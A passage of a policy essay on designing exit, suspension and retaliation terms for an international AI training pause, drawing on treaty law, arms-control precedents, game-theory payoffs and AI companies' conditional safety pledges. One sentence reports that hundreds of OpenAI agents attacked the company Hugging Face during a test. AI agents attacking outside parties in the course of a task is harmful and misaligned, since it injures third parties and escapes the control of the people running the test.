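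If one party is sure to exploit the lower threshold, the strict rule gives the better average result unless each party's yearly risk of an accidental exit exceeds 20 percent. If nobody would exploit it, the lower threshold is better at any level of risk. The choice therefore depends on whether the parties worry more about opportunism or about one another's political instability. The comparison also assumes that departures are independent. If one crisis could make several governments leave at once, or if one withdrawal tends to lead to others, a spare member protects the pause less than it does in the table.

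A long notice period can reduce accidental lapses without weakening the threat, because a government that gave notice by mistake or under passing domestic pressure has time to change its mind.

### When one racer destroys the benefit for everyone

The example has so far assumed that a pause by four parties is nearly as useful as a pause by five. That is reasonable if the main danger comes from the overall pace of AI development, but Scher and colleagues believe the danger is that somebody, anywhere, builds a system that nobody can control, in which case the assumption is wrong. Suppose the benefit exists only while all five pause. They still get 8 each if they all do. If D leaves, the other four get −7 each by continuing to pause, since they bear the full burden of pausing and get no benefit, and 0 each by racing.

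The threat to lapse is now credible. The argument about accidents is also much weaker, because a lower threshold would only keep four parties in a pause that no longer protects them.

The lapse rule may not deter D. If D leaves, it gives up 8 and enters a race worth 0, but it starts first. It will stay only if it expects its head start to be worth less than 8. Suppose D sees a 10 percent chance that starting early will give it a lasting lead. If D values that lead at 60, the head start is worth 6 and D stays. If D values the lead at 100, the head start is worth 10 and D leaves, even though it knows the pause will end.

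A longer notice period shortens D's head start, though it doesn't change how much D values each month of it. If each month is worth 2 to D and the others need six months to respond, one month's notice leaves D a five-month lead worth 10. Three months' notice leaves a three-month lead worth 6, so D stays. This works only if the lapse frees the others on the same day as D, with no notice periods of their own.

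However, racing may be worth much less than 0. If each additional racer makes a catastrophe more likely, the four might prefer holding back, at −7, to joining a race they value at −20. Their threat to lapse would then again not be credible, and it would be least useful to the governments that fear AI most. This helps explain why MIRI's draft relies on making D give up its chips rather than on releasing D's rivals from the pause.

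A real pause would probably involve both kinds of departure. A's departure could destroy most of the benefit, but if D left, the others would lose more by ending the pause than by continuing without D. A lapse clause that names only A and B would therefore contain only threats that the parties are likely to carry out. But it would not discourage D from leaving, so the others would need a response short of ending the pause that takes more from D than the 4 it gains by leaving.

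## Responses short of ending the pause

If D seriously violates the agreement instead of leaving it, Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets the other parties suspend it, wholly or in part. Governments have also written more gradual responses into particular treaties, with mixed results.

### What Article 60 allows

Article 60 applies only to a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. The International Law Commission chose "material" over "fundamental" because a supporting provision may be the reason a state agreed to join. Inspection could be such a provision in an AI pause, so D could be in material breach if it locked the inspectors out, even if it hadn't trained anything.

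Even a very serious breach doesn't automatically end a treaty, and a state can't end one just by alleging a violation. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may invoke the breach as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties may unanimously agree to suspend or end it, either between themselves and the violator or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

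Under Article 60(2)(c), any party other than the one in breach may suspend the treaty for itself if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party" regarding its remaining obligations.

This rule began with Canada's complaint about an earlier draft, which let a single injured party suspend the treaty only toward the violator. Canada pointed out that this does not help when the parties have promised not to do something. A state cannot resume the forbidden activity toward the violator without breaking its promise to everyone else.

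In a report to the International Law Commission, Waldock thought Canada's proposed exception was too broad. He reasoned that states usually forbid an activity because it harms the general interest, and that one state's violation seldom makes the ban less worth keeping among the others. He accepted an exception for special types of treaty, such as disarmament treaties, where one breach tends to undermine the whole arrangement. The Commission's final commentary also gives the example of disarmament, where a state that kept its promise to the other parties might be unable to protect itself while the violator armed.

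Waldock's wording would have let any party withdraw in such a case, but Article 60(2)(c) permits only suspension. The final text also added "in whole or in part" to the Commission's draft of this paragraph, so a party to an AI pause could suspend the compute limit and keep the inspections.

Suspending a treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is slow. Article 65 requires a state to notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months, although it may act sooner in cases of special urgency. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, any of them can start a conciliation procedure, but the result isn't binding. Sweden asked whether the procedure was fast enough when the convention was still a draft. It is too slow for an AI pause, because the accused party could object and keep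 training during the dispute.

Waiting also carries a legal risk, because under Article 45 a state that knows about a breach but acts as though the treaty continues may lose the right to invoke that breach. A pause agreement should therefore say that a party keeps its rights if it consults first. Article 60 allows this, because it doesn't affect treaty provisions that apply to a breach. But a party might claim that its Article 60 rights exist alongside the treaty's own procedure, so the agreement should also say which comes first.

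### Is an AI pause like a disarmament treaty?

If A's main fear is that B will overtake it, the comparison is close. A cannot train only against B, and it may be unable to protect itself while it observes the limit. It is harder to say how large the breach must be. The words refer to the character of the treaty, so A could argue that any material breach frees it, even a modest one by E. On a narrower reading, A would be free only if E's particular run had changed everyone's position. The drafters could avoid the argument by stating how large an overrun must be to free the other parties.

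Sweden suggested a test that suits a conditional pause better. It would free a state if the violator's participation had been an essential condition of that state's joining. A could then respond fully to a breach by B, without whom it would never have signed, but not to one by E. Article 60 doesn't contain this test, but a treaty could add it by naming the states concerned.

The comparison fails if A fears the training itself. In that case, D's violation would not make it less desirable for the other four to hold back, and suspension would allow them to do more of what the treaty exists to prevent. Waldock said the same about the desirability of compliance with most prohibitions after a violation.

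### The escalator clause of 1930

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the 1922 limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States, the British Empire and Japan accepted the new limits, but France and Italy did not, and Britain worried about what they would build. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, let a party exceed its limits if it judged that an outsider's construction materially affected its national security. The party had to tell the others how many tons it would add, in which class of ship, and why. The others could then increase their own tonnage in proportion.

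Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The treaty had less than six months left, so the case offers little evidence of how the clause would have worked over a longer period.

In an AI pause, the clause would let the state facing Finke's outsider ask for a higher limit instead of leaving. That state would still judge the threat for itself, but it would have less to gain by exaggerating it, because its partners could match the increase. The drawback is that all of them may end up training larger models because of one outsider.

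The weaker treaty that followed Japan's walkout in 1936 shows the difference between an automatic step and a negotiated one. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would revert to 16 inches if any signatory of the 1922 treaty failed to accept it. Japan stayed out, so the limit rose. The maximum size of a battleship also rose, from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, but according to the naval-history website Navy General Board, the treaty did not make that increase automatic. It came later, after some complicated diplomacy. The members of an AI pause might not have time for such negotiations.

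### Iran's stepwise cuts and the return of sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to abandon them in steps, usually about two months apart.

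In July 2019 Iran exceeded the 2015 nuclear deal's cap on its stock of enriched uranium, and then the 3.67 percent cap on enrichment. It then dropped the limits on centrifuge research, resumed enrichment at an underground site and, in January 2020, rejected any limit on the number of its centrifuges. Iran relied on a clause in the deal that let a participant stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if others failed to perform theirs. It promised to reverse each step if the remaining parties made up for the American sanctions.

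By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and had cut back inspections. These steps put pressure mainly on the European governments, which had stayed in the nuclear deal but could not make the United States return. The steps were also less reversible than Iran claimed, because it could dilute the uranium but would keep what it had learned about advanced centrifuges.

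The other side could respond through snapback, a mechanism in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal. Any participant could notify the Council that another was significantly failing to meet its commitments. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because any permanent member could veto that vote, Iran's allies could not prevent the sanctions from returning.

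Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief received only four votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 28 September (still the 27th in New York). Iran, Russia and China called their return legally void. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal.

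Snapback worked as a procedure, since a divided Council could not stop it. But it failed to bring Iran back to the limits, at least in its first year, and Iran still keeps inspectors out. By the time the Europeans acted, Iran had been enriching far above the agreed level for years, and Israel and the United States had bombed its facilities that June. An AI pause could use the same procedure much earlier. A response would take effect on a set date unless the parties voted to stop it, which avoids the deadlock that consensus has produced in the NPT. But snapback didn't require the accuser to prove anything to an independent body first, and an AI agreement probably should.

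### Suspension in three arms-control treaties

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, complaining about NATO's enlargement and the failure of NATO states to ratify an updated version. The treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, so Russia cited the kind of exceptional circumstances that would have justified withdrawing, but remained a party.

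In November 2011, after waiting almost four years, the United States and its NATO allies stopped giving Russia data and accepting its inspections under the treaty. They continued to do both for the other parties, and the United States said it would still observe the limits on weapons. This illustrates Canada's point, since a state can withhold information from one party but can't exceed its tank limit toward that party alone. Russia left the treaty on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members announced the same day that they would suspend it.

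New START followed a similar course. In February 2023, with inspections already stopped, Russia suspended the treaty but promised to stay within its numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It then withheld its own data and notifications in stages, calling these steps countermeasures, meaning otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to push a violator back into compliance. Neither side abandoned the limits, but without inspections each grew less able to check the other. The treaty expired in February 2026 with inspections still suspended.

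The United States was slow to act on Russia's breach of the INF Treaty, but eventually withdrew altogether. It publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. Years of meetings failed to settle the dispute, and in December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations because of the breach and gave the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal. Russia then suspended the treaty too. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later.

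The double step in February matters for an AI pause because a state that claims a breach can try to free itself at once, without waiting out its notice period. A could do the same by claiming, rightly or wrongly, that B had breached the pause.

None of these suspensions restored compliance. That is weak evidence against suspension, because governments mostly suspend agreements when relations are already bad. New START suggests that major powers may keep a limit for a while after they stop inspecting each other, although they could count missiles from space far more easily than they could measure training runs.

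### How harsh should the response be?

In game theory, parties that deal with each other repeatedly can keep cooperating if each expects that cheating now would leave it worse off later. The harshest strategy is grim trigger, under which one violation ends cooperation permanently. Under a milder strategy, the other parties punish a violation for a limited time and then resume cooperating. Grim trigger deters cheating more strongly, but it would also end cooperation permanently if inspectors reported a violation by mistake.

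Suppose the five parties from the earlier example receive an inspection report every quarter. Each gets 2 a quarter while all five pause and nothing while all of them race, which matches the earlier payoffs of 8 and 0 a year. A party that secretly trains for one quarter gets 3, which is 1 more than it gets by pausing. The inspectors catch 80 percent of cheats and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of quarters when nobody cheats, so cheating increases the chance of an alarm by 75 percentage points. The table covers the next five years, with each response starting in the quarter after an alarm.

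| Response to an alarm | Expected cost of cheating in the first quarter | Each party's total if nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A higher limit for one quarter, which halves everyone's payoff | 0.7 | 39.1 |
| No limit for one quarter | 1.4 | 38.2 |
| No limit for a year | 5.0 | 34.0 |
| No limit ever again | 18.7 | 25.7 |

Honest parties would get 40 if there were no false alarms. The mildest response doesn't deter cheating, because a cheat loses less from it than the 1 it gains. Removing the limit for one quarter is just enough to deter cheating. Permanent retaliation is a far stronger deterrent than these parties need, and it makes them lose over a third of the value of the pause, because the chance of getting through twenty quarters without a false alarm is only 36 percent. But if cheating for one quarter were worth 10, as it might be to a state close to a decisive advance, only permanent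 retaliation would deter it.

Better inspection eases this trade-off. Suppose two teams must each confirm the violation, and their errors are independent. Together they would catch only 64 percent of cheats, but false alarms would fall to 0.25 percent. Under permanent retaliation, honest parties would then be left with about 39.1, and a cheat would lose about 23.7. A cheat's loss rises, even though the inspectors catch fewer cheats, because the pause it stands to lose would probably have lasted. This result requires the teams' errors to be independent, which they would not be if both teams relied on the same faulty chip records.

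Proportionate retaliation can escalate after a false alarm, a risk the table leaves out. An honest party punished over a false alarm may regard the others' response as a violation and retaliate, and the others may then retaliate again. A response therefore needs a fixed end date, and the parties need to agree beforehand that nobody may retaliate against it.

### A ladder for an AI pause

The parties could combine these devices in a ladder of responses, starting with the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The time limits below are illustrative.

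| Step | Trigger | What happens | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A party reports a suspected overrun | The accused party explains it and shares its records | Up to 14 days |
| Inspection | The explanation doesn't satisfy the reporting party | Two teams examine the site separately | Up to 30 days |
| Time to cure | Both teams confirm the overrun | The violator stops, deletes the model and leaves the chips idle for a time | 30 days |
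| Limited rise | The violator doesn't cure the breach, or has refused inspection | Everyone's limit doubles to 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 months, then back to the old limit |
| Suspension | The breach continues and the other parties don't vote to keep the limit | The limit stops applying, but inspections and emergency contacts continue | 6 months |
| Lapse | A or B is still in breach when the suspension ends | The pause ends for everyone | Permanent |

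Consultation comes first partly because, as Helfer notes, international law already directs states to negotiate when a treaty becomes too burdensome, and they may agree on anything from a temporary suspension to new terms. The limited rise and the suspension would take effect automatically unless, say, three of the four other parties voted against them. As under snapback, one ally of the violator could not block the response alone.

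The limited rise is the step that addresses the difficulty with D. In the yearly example, D gets 12 if it trains while the others pause, compared with 8 if all five pause. If the others relax their restraint by half, and this halves both the burden on them and the benefit to everyone, D gets only 6 and would have done better to stay in the pause. The other four get 2.5 each instead of 5, whereas a full lapse would leave them with nothing. Relaxing by just over a third would be enough to deter D and leave the others about 3.3 each.

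They would still prefer not to relax at all, so D may doubt that they will. But a threat is easier to believe if they would lose 1.7 by carrying it out than if they would lose 5. Nobody knows how many FLOP correspond to a third of the parties' restraint, so doubling the limit is a guess. The technical body would have to revise the limit as training methods improved.

### Three violations on the ladder

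Suppose a company in D restarts a failed training run, miscounts the compute and finishes at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. D admits the error during consultation. The inspectors confirm it, and D deletes the model and switches the chips off for a few weeks. Nobody else's limit changes. A hidden copy of the model might survive, but exceeding the compute limit by a fifth gives D little advantage. The ladder works well in this case, provided a second overrun within, say, a year leads straight to the limited rise. Otherwise D could repeatedly exceed its limit and avoid the rise by correcting each overrun within the time to cure.

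A disputed accusation is harder to handle. A might claim that B has a secret cluster inside a military base but refuse to reveal the intelligence behind the claim. Under the ladder, B must admit inspectors to the site within the 30 days. If they find nothing, the case is closed. If B refuses, everyone's limit doubles without a finding of guilt. The higher limit only partly protects A if B is training at ten times the original limit. If B is only guarding military secrets, the damage is limited and ends after six months.

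To get a higher limit, A might accuse B of hiding chips at a base that B would never open. The agreement could allow each party only one or two inspection demands a year and let B offer other evidence, such as power records, for the inspectors to judge. Either way, the dispute would reach a result in about six weeks, whereas the argument over the Russian missile lasted five years.

The ladder works badly when a leading power openly resumes. Suppose A announces a run of 10^26 FLOP. There is nothing to investigate, and A won't cure a deliberate breach. Raising everyone else's limit to 2 × 10^24 would still leave A's run fifty times larger. If B had to go through every step, it would wait 74 days for the higher limit and another six months for suspension, over eight months in all, and A would use that time to extend its lead.

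An open resumption by A or B should therefore trigger suspension immediately. B would still need time to restart but would not need permission. One advantage of suspension over immediate lapse is that inspectors stay in place for six months, while A might still change its policy. A reversal seems unlikely once A has trained the model, unless domestic politics turn against it. If A withdraws lawfully, it commits no breach, so the treaty should also let suspension begin on the day A's withdrawal takes effect.

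### When the training itself is the danger

In all of these steps except consultation, inspection and cure, the other parties respond to D's extra training by training more themselves. That makes sense if they mainly fear falling behind, because matching D's increase restores the balance, but it makes much less sense if any frontier training run could produce a system that nobody can control. Suppose each state that trains without limits creates a 2 percent chance of catastrophe a year, independently of the others. The yearly risk is then 2 percent if only D does so and 9.6 percent if the other four join it.

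Some governments would match D because they think a more careful state should stay ahead and could use its models to defend against D's. The argument holds only if such defense is possible and A is much safer than D and stays that way while racing, when it will be under pressure to cut testing. Being first doesn't help A if its models are as uncontrollable as D's.

Governments with this fear need penalties that take something else away from D. The Europeans responded to Iran's centrifuges by restoring sanctions, not by building their own. On the same timetable as the ladder, the other four states could stop selling D chips, close their markets to its AI companies or cut off its access to their existing models. To deter D in the example, these losses would have to exceed the 4 a year it gains by training.

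Like a duty to return imported chips, such penalties would hurt E far more than A. They also take effect slowly. Sanctions did not prevent Iran from enriching to 60 percent, and a state that had stockpiled chips could finish several training runs before a ban on new chips began to hurt. An agreement based on this fear would therefore need to put the penalties in place before anyone defects, for example by delivering chips in small batches and stopping deliveries when a party refuses inspection.

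The two groups of governments may well be members of the same pause. A could insist on the right to match B, while C believes that matching would make everyone less safe. The ladder could accommodate both by allowing, but not requiring, members to train up to the higher limit. But C would still bear the risk from A's additional training, so it might demand that members try trade penalties first and raise the limit only if those fail.

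## Exit terms in AI companies' own pledges

AI companies have already faced the question that divides A and C, whether to match a less careful rival. Their safety policies are mostly promises about testing and safeguards, not limits on compute, but keeping those promises can require a company to delay a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each included terms that loosen their promises when competitors don't show similar restraint.

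### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. This duty didn't depend on what other companies did. But Anthropic could always rewrite the policy, and in earlier versions it warned that it might do so if other developers weren't keeping similar commitments.

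Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, summarizes two of the company's reasons. The first is that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards while others didn't, and less responsible developers might then take the lead. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission could force it to pause.

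Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, this appendix requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

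Anthropic must delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but ends early if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If instead Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

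In the hardest case, which falls between these two situations, one competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards, and the appendix requires no delay. Viewed as a conditional pause, Anthropic's pledge lapses if even one relevant competitor is careless in this way.

When the leader delays, it also uses up the lead that its duty to delay depends on. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and stops work on its next model. If its rivals carry on, they catch up after about three months, and Anthropic is then free to resume whether or not it has solved the safety problem. A treaty can avoid this by holding back the rivals too.

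The appendix doesn't name anyone to decide which situation applies. Under the rest of the policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on development plans. They also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway. Anthropic must then publish an analysis of its competitors, with redactions. This is a little like the NPT's requirement for written reasons, and in both cases the party that wants to be released decides whether its reasons are sufficient.

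Anthropic doesn't have to announce in advance that a delay is ending. On a plain reading, the duty to delay would return if the company regained a clear lead. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, so the appendix sets a minimum.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The appendix had its first real test on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

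It is unclear whether the filing activated the duty to delay. The policy applies the label "highly capable" to individual models, so the duty would apply only if Anthropic were about to develop such a model and had clear evidence that its competitors were not. The filing didn't identify the future models or give a date, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

Even specialists with access to the company's data found the threshold hard to judge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's unredacted August risk report. It calculated that the private figures implied a 1.97-fold speedup in progress, just short of the required doubling. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. A rival deciding whether Anthropic was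 bound would have had only the public version of the report, which METR thought understated the acceleration.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exit term to its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. According to the technology news site The Decoder, an internal advisory group makes recommendations on safeguards, but management decides.

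Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause, but it is stricter than Anthropic's appendix in one respect. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has changed the situation, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. When nobody knows what the others are doing, only OpenAI is bound. OpenAI's trigger is also easier to observe, because a release is public, unlike most training runs.

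The practical value of this strictness depends on the pledge's requirements, because an exit term matters less if the pledge already allows most of what the company might want to do. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for leaving the level of assurance open and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

Google DeepMind used the loosest wording. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how many others would have to do so, or how it would judge similarity.

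| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What releases the company | Losing a significant lead, or a competitor with a highly capable model and weak safeguards | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Other organizations not adopting similar protocols |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and trust | Management, with advice from an internal group | Not specified in the clause |
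| Evidence | Clear or strong evidence before the duty applies, but only the company's own belief to end a delay based on its lead | Rigorous confirmation that the risks have changed | Not specified in the clause |
| Notice | None required | Public acknowledgement, with no waiting period | Not specified in the clause |
| Does the duty return? | Yes, if the situation recurs | Not specified in the clause | Not specified in the clause |

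None of the three terms requires an outsider to confirm that its condition has been met, and none gives competitors a notice period in which to respond.

### What Amodei offered in September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive went beyond the policy by calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

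Anthropic's CEO proposed three steps, but the company committed to only one of them on its own, which was to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavorable.

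The other steps depended on other companies and on governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law required it. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei ranked these agreements by difficulty, from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses up to a full slowdown "or even 'pause'".

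OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied within hours. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that he agreed with the need to slow down and wrote "we will do the same" about the evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports support from Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but quotes no commitment from either. So the only pledge a rival matched was to allow observation. Amodei and Altman apparently attached no exit terms to it, and neither made his pledge depend on the other's.

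Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led their authoritarian rivals, chiefly China's, because those rivals would otherwise pull ahead. This applies the logic of Anthropic's appendix to a whole country. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he later put China only six to twelve months behind. Democracies therefore could not gain two years by themselves unless their lead grew, which may be one reason he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

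Infobae objected that Anthropic's only unilateral offer was to be monitored, and that slowing down always depended on others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay, and he apparently didn't make it depend on any rival. A company can evidently hold back alone for a while. But six weeks is only about an eighth to a quarter of Amodei's estimate of the American lead, so it doesn't show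 much about whether Anthropic would accept a delay that threatened the whole lead.

Amodei made a broader promise in the same essay. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the appendix, this promise makes no exception for reckless competitors. But it depends entirely on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders, who would have to conclude that their own business could not be done safely.

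### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, auditors and board reviews. Amodei thinks it recommends steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

The accord has no legal force, so a company doesn't need an exit clause to stop following it. Leaving the accord would do less direct damage than leaving a pause. If Meta dismissed its auditor, Google would only save some money by dismissing its own. The accord may therefore be fairly stable, but mainly because it requires little that a competitor could exploit.

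*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin doubts what Anthropic stands for. His reasons include the loss of the company's unilateral promise to pause and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

### Why a company can leave more easily than a state

A company rarely needs to invoke a release term, because it can rewrite the pledge. Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times in less than five months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could drop a commitment without advance notice. OpenAI also states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it intends to keep changing the framework.

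Two of Anthropic's revisions redefined the threshold that triggers its duty to delay. In July, for example, it specified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic doesn't seem to have used this change to escape the duty, since it declared the threshold met four months later. But a treaty member could not redefine the trigger for its own obligations without the other members' consent.

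Breaches are also hard for outsiders to see. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days later than its own rules allowed, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six in the next version of those rules. The lapse was minor and the company reported it voluntarily, but a competitor could hardly have discovered it otherwise. Embedded evaluators could make breaches easier to detect, but Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution cautions that the arrangement will remain "company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the details.

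If an evaluator finds a breach, other companies have no equivalent of Article 60. They can respond only by changing their own policies, which they could already do.

### What antitrust law allows

Companies could try to fix these weaknesses by signing a pause agreement with one another, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors make an agreement solely to restrict output, courts treat it as illegal without examining its effects. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might see a joint slowdown this way, and that a safety justification would then probably fail.

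According to the firm, a promise to "collectively slow capability development" is much riskier under antitrust law than a joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own timetable. A court would probably judge the research venture by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, and existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover it. Embedded evaluators avoid the problem because they don't require companies to coordinate with each other, which helps explain why OpenAI could adopt them so quickly too.

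Precise exit terms could increase the legal risk. A document that states when each company may resume training, how much notice it must give and what releases the others from their pledges would be strong evidence that they had agreed to stop. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their conditions separate and vague, even though a conditional pause needs shared, precise ones.

Amodei wants the government to mediate or to waive antitrust rules where necessary. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, which is true of measures it takes alone. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes waivers because he thinks a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology. His objection has some merit for exit terms, since the largest companies could use them to decide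 whose conduct counts as a reason to resume. A treaty would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because governments would impose the limit on companies by law.

### The case for release terms, and how they can feed one another

Anthropic fears falling behind, and this is also its main argument for release terms. It argues that a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. One company's pause might not reduce the risk to the public, because that risk depends on what all developers do.

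This is a good argument against an unconditional promise to stop indefinitely. It is weaker against short delays, as Anthropic's own six weeks suggest. It also assumes the careful company really is more careful, which each company is likely to believe about itself.

Critics can argue that these terms together let the least careful company set the standard for the others, even if every company keeps its word. Suppose a fourth company releases a dangerous model with few safeguards. OpenAI confirms this and lowers its requirements, but stays somewhat more careful than the newcomer. Anthropic then finds that two competitors cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, so its duty to match careful competitors no longer applies. Google DeepMind sees that fewer companies follow similar protocols and relaxes its own.

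OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk meaningfully should slow this process, but an increase of the same size looks smaller as the total grows. Suppose the newcomer creates a 4 percent yearly risk of catastrophe and the three others 0.5 percent each, for a total of roughly 5.5 percent. If one of those three relaxes and its share rises to 1.5 percent, the total rises by 18 percent. When the second does the same, the total rises by another 15 percent, and when the third does, by 13 percent. The third company has the best case for calling its contribution marginal, although the three together have raised the risk by more than half.

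As with retaliation between states, a false alarm could start this. OpenAI's public acknowledgement would let a wrongly suspected rival correct the mistake, but without a notice period the correction might come too late.

Amodei's proposed legislation would take some of these decisions away from the companies. Regulators could block a model's release, or even its training inside a company, if they considered the risk unacceptable. An American developer could then no longer cite another American developer as grounds for abandoning its pledge. It could still ask the government to relax the rules because of China, but a public authority would judge whether the condition for doing so had been met.

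## Whether easy exit makes joining safer

AI companies keep exit terms in their pledges because each fears being held back while a rival is free. A government considering a pause would have the same fear and might want an easy way out, but every other party would get the same way out.

### Helfer's trade-off

Helfer analyzes exit clauses in two stages. In the first, before a treaty takes effect, an exit clause serves as insurance, which should persuade more governments to ratify and to accept stricter obligations. State C, for example, might agree to a limit of 10^24 FLOP if it can leave within months, but insist on 10^25 if it must stay for five years.

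Once the treaty is in force, easy exit causes two kinds of harm. Governments may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. States that want to cooperate also have less reason to spend money on compliance if they expect their partners to leave. In an AI pause, state A might keep its chips assembled and its training staff together instead of converting its data centers to other work. A could then restart faster, and state B would have reason to doubt that A meant to stay.

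If exit terms are strict, some governments won't sign, and others may sign and then cheat when compliance becomes more burdensome than they expected. Helfer also points out that strict terms keep out governments that aren't serious, while lenient ones give members that would otherwise habitually break the rules a lawful way to leave.

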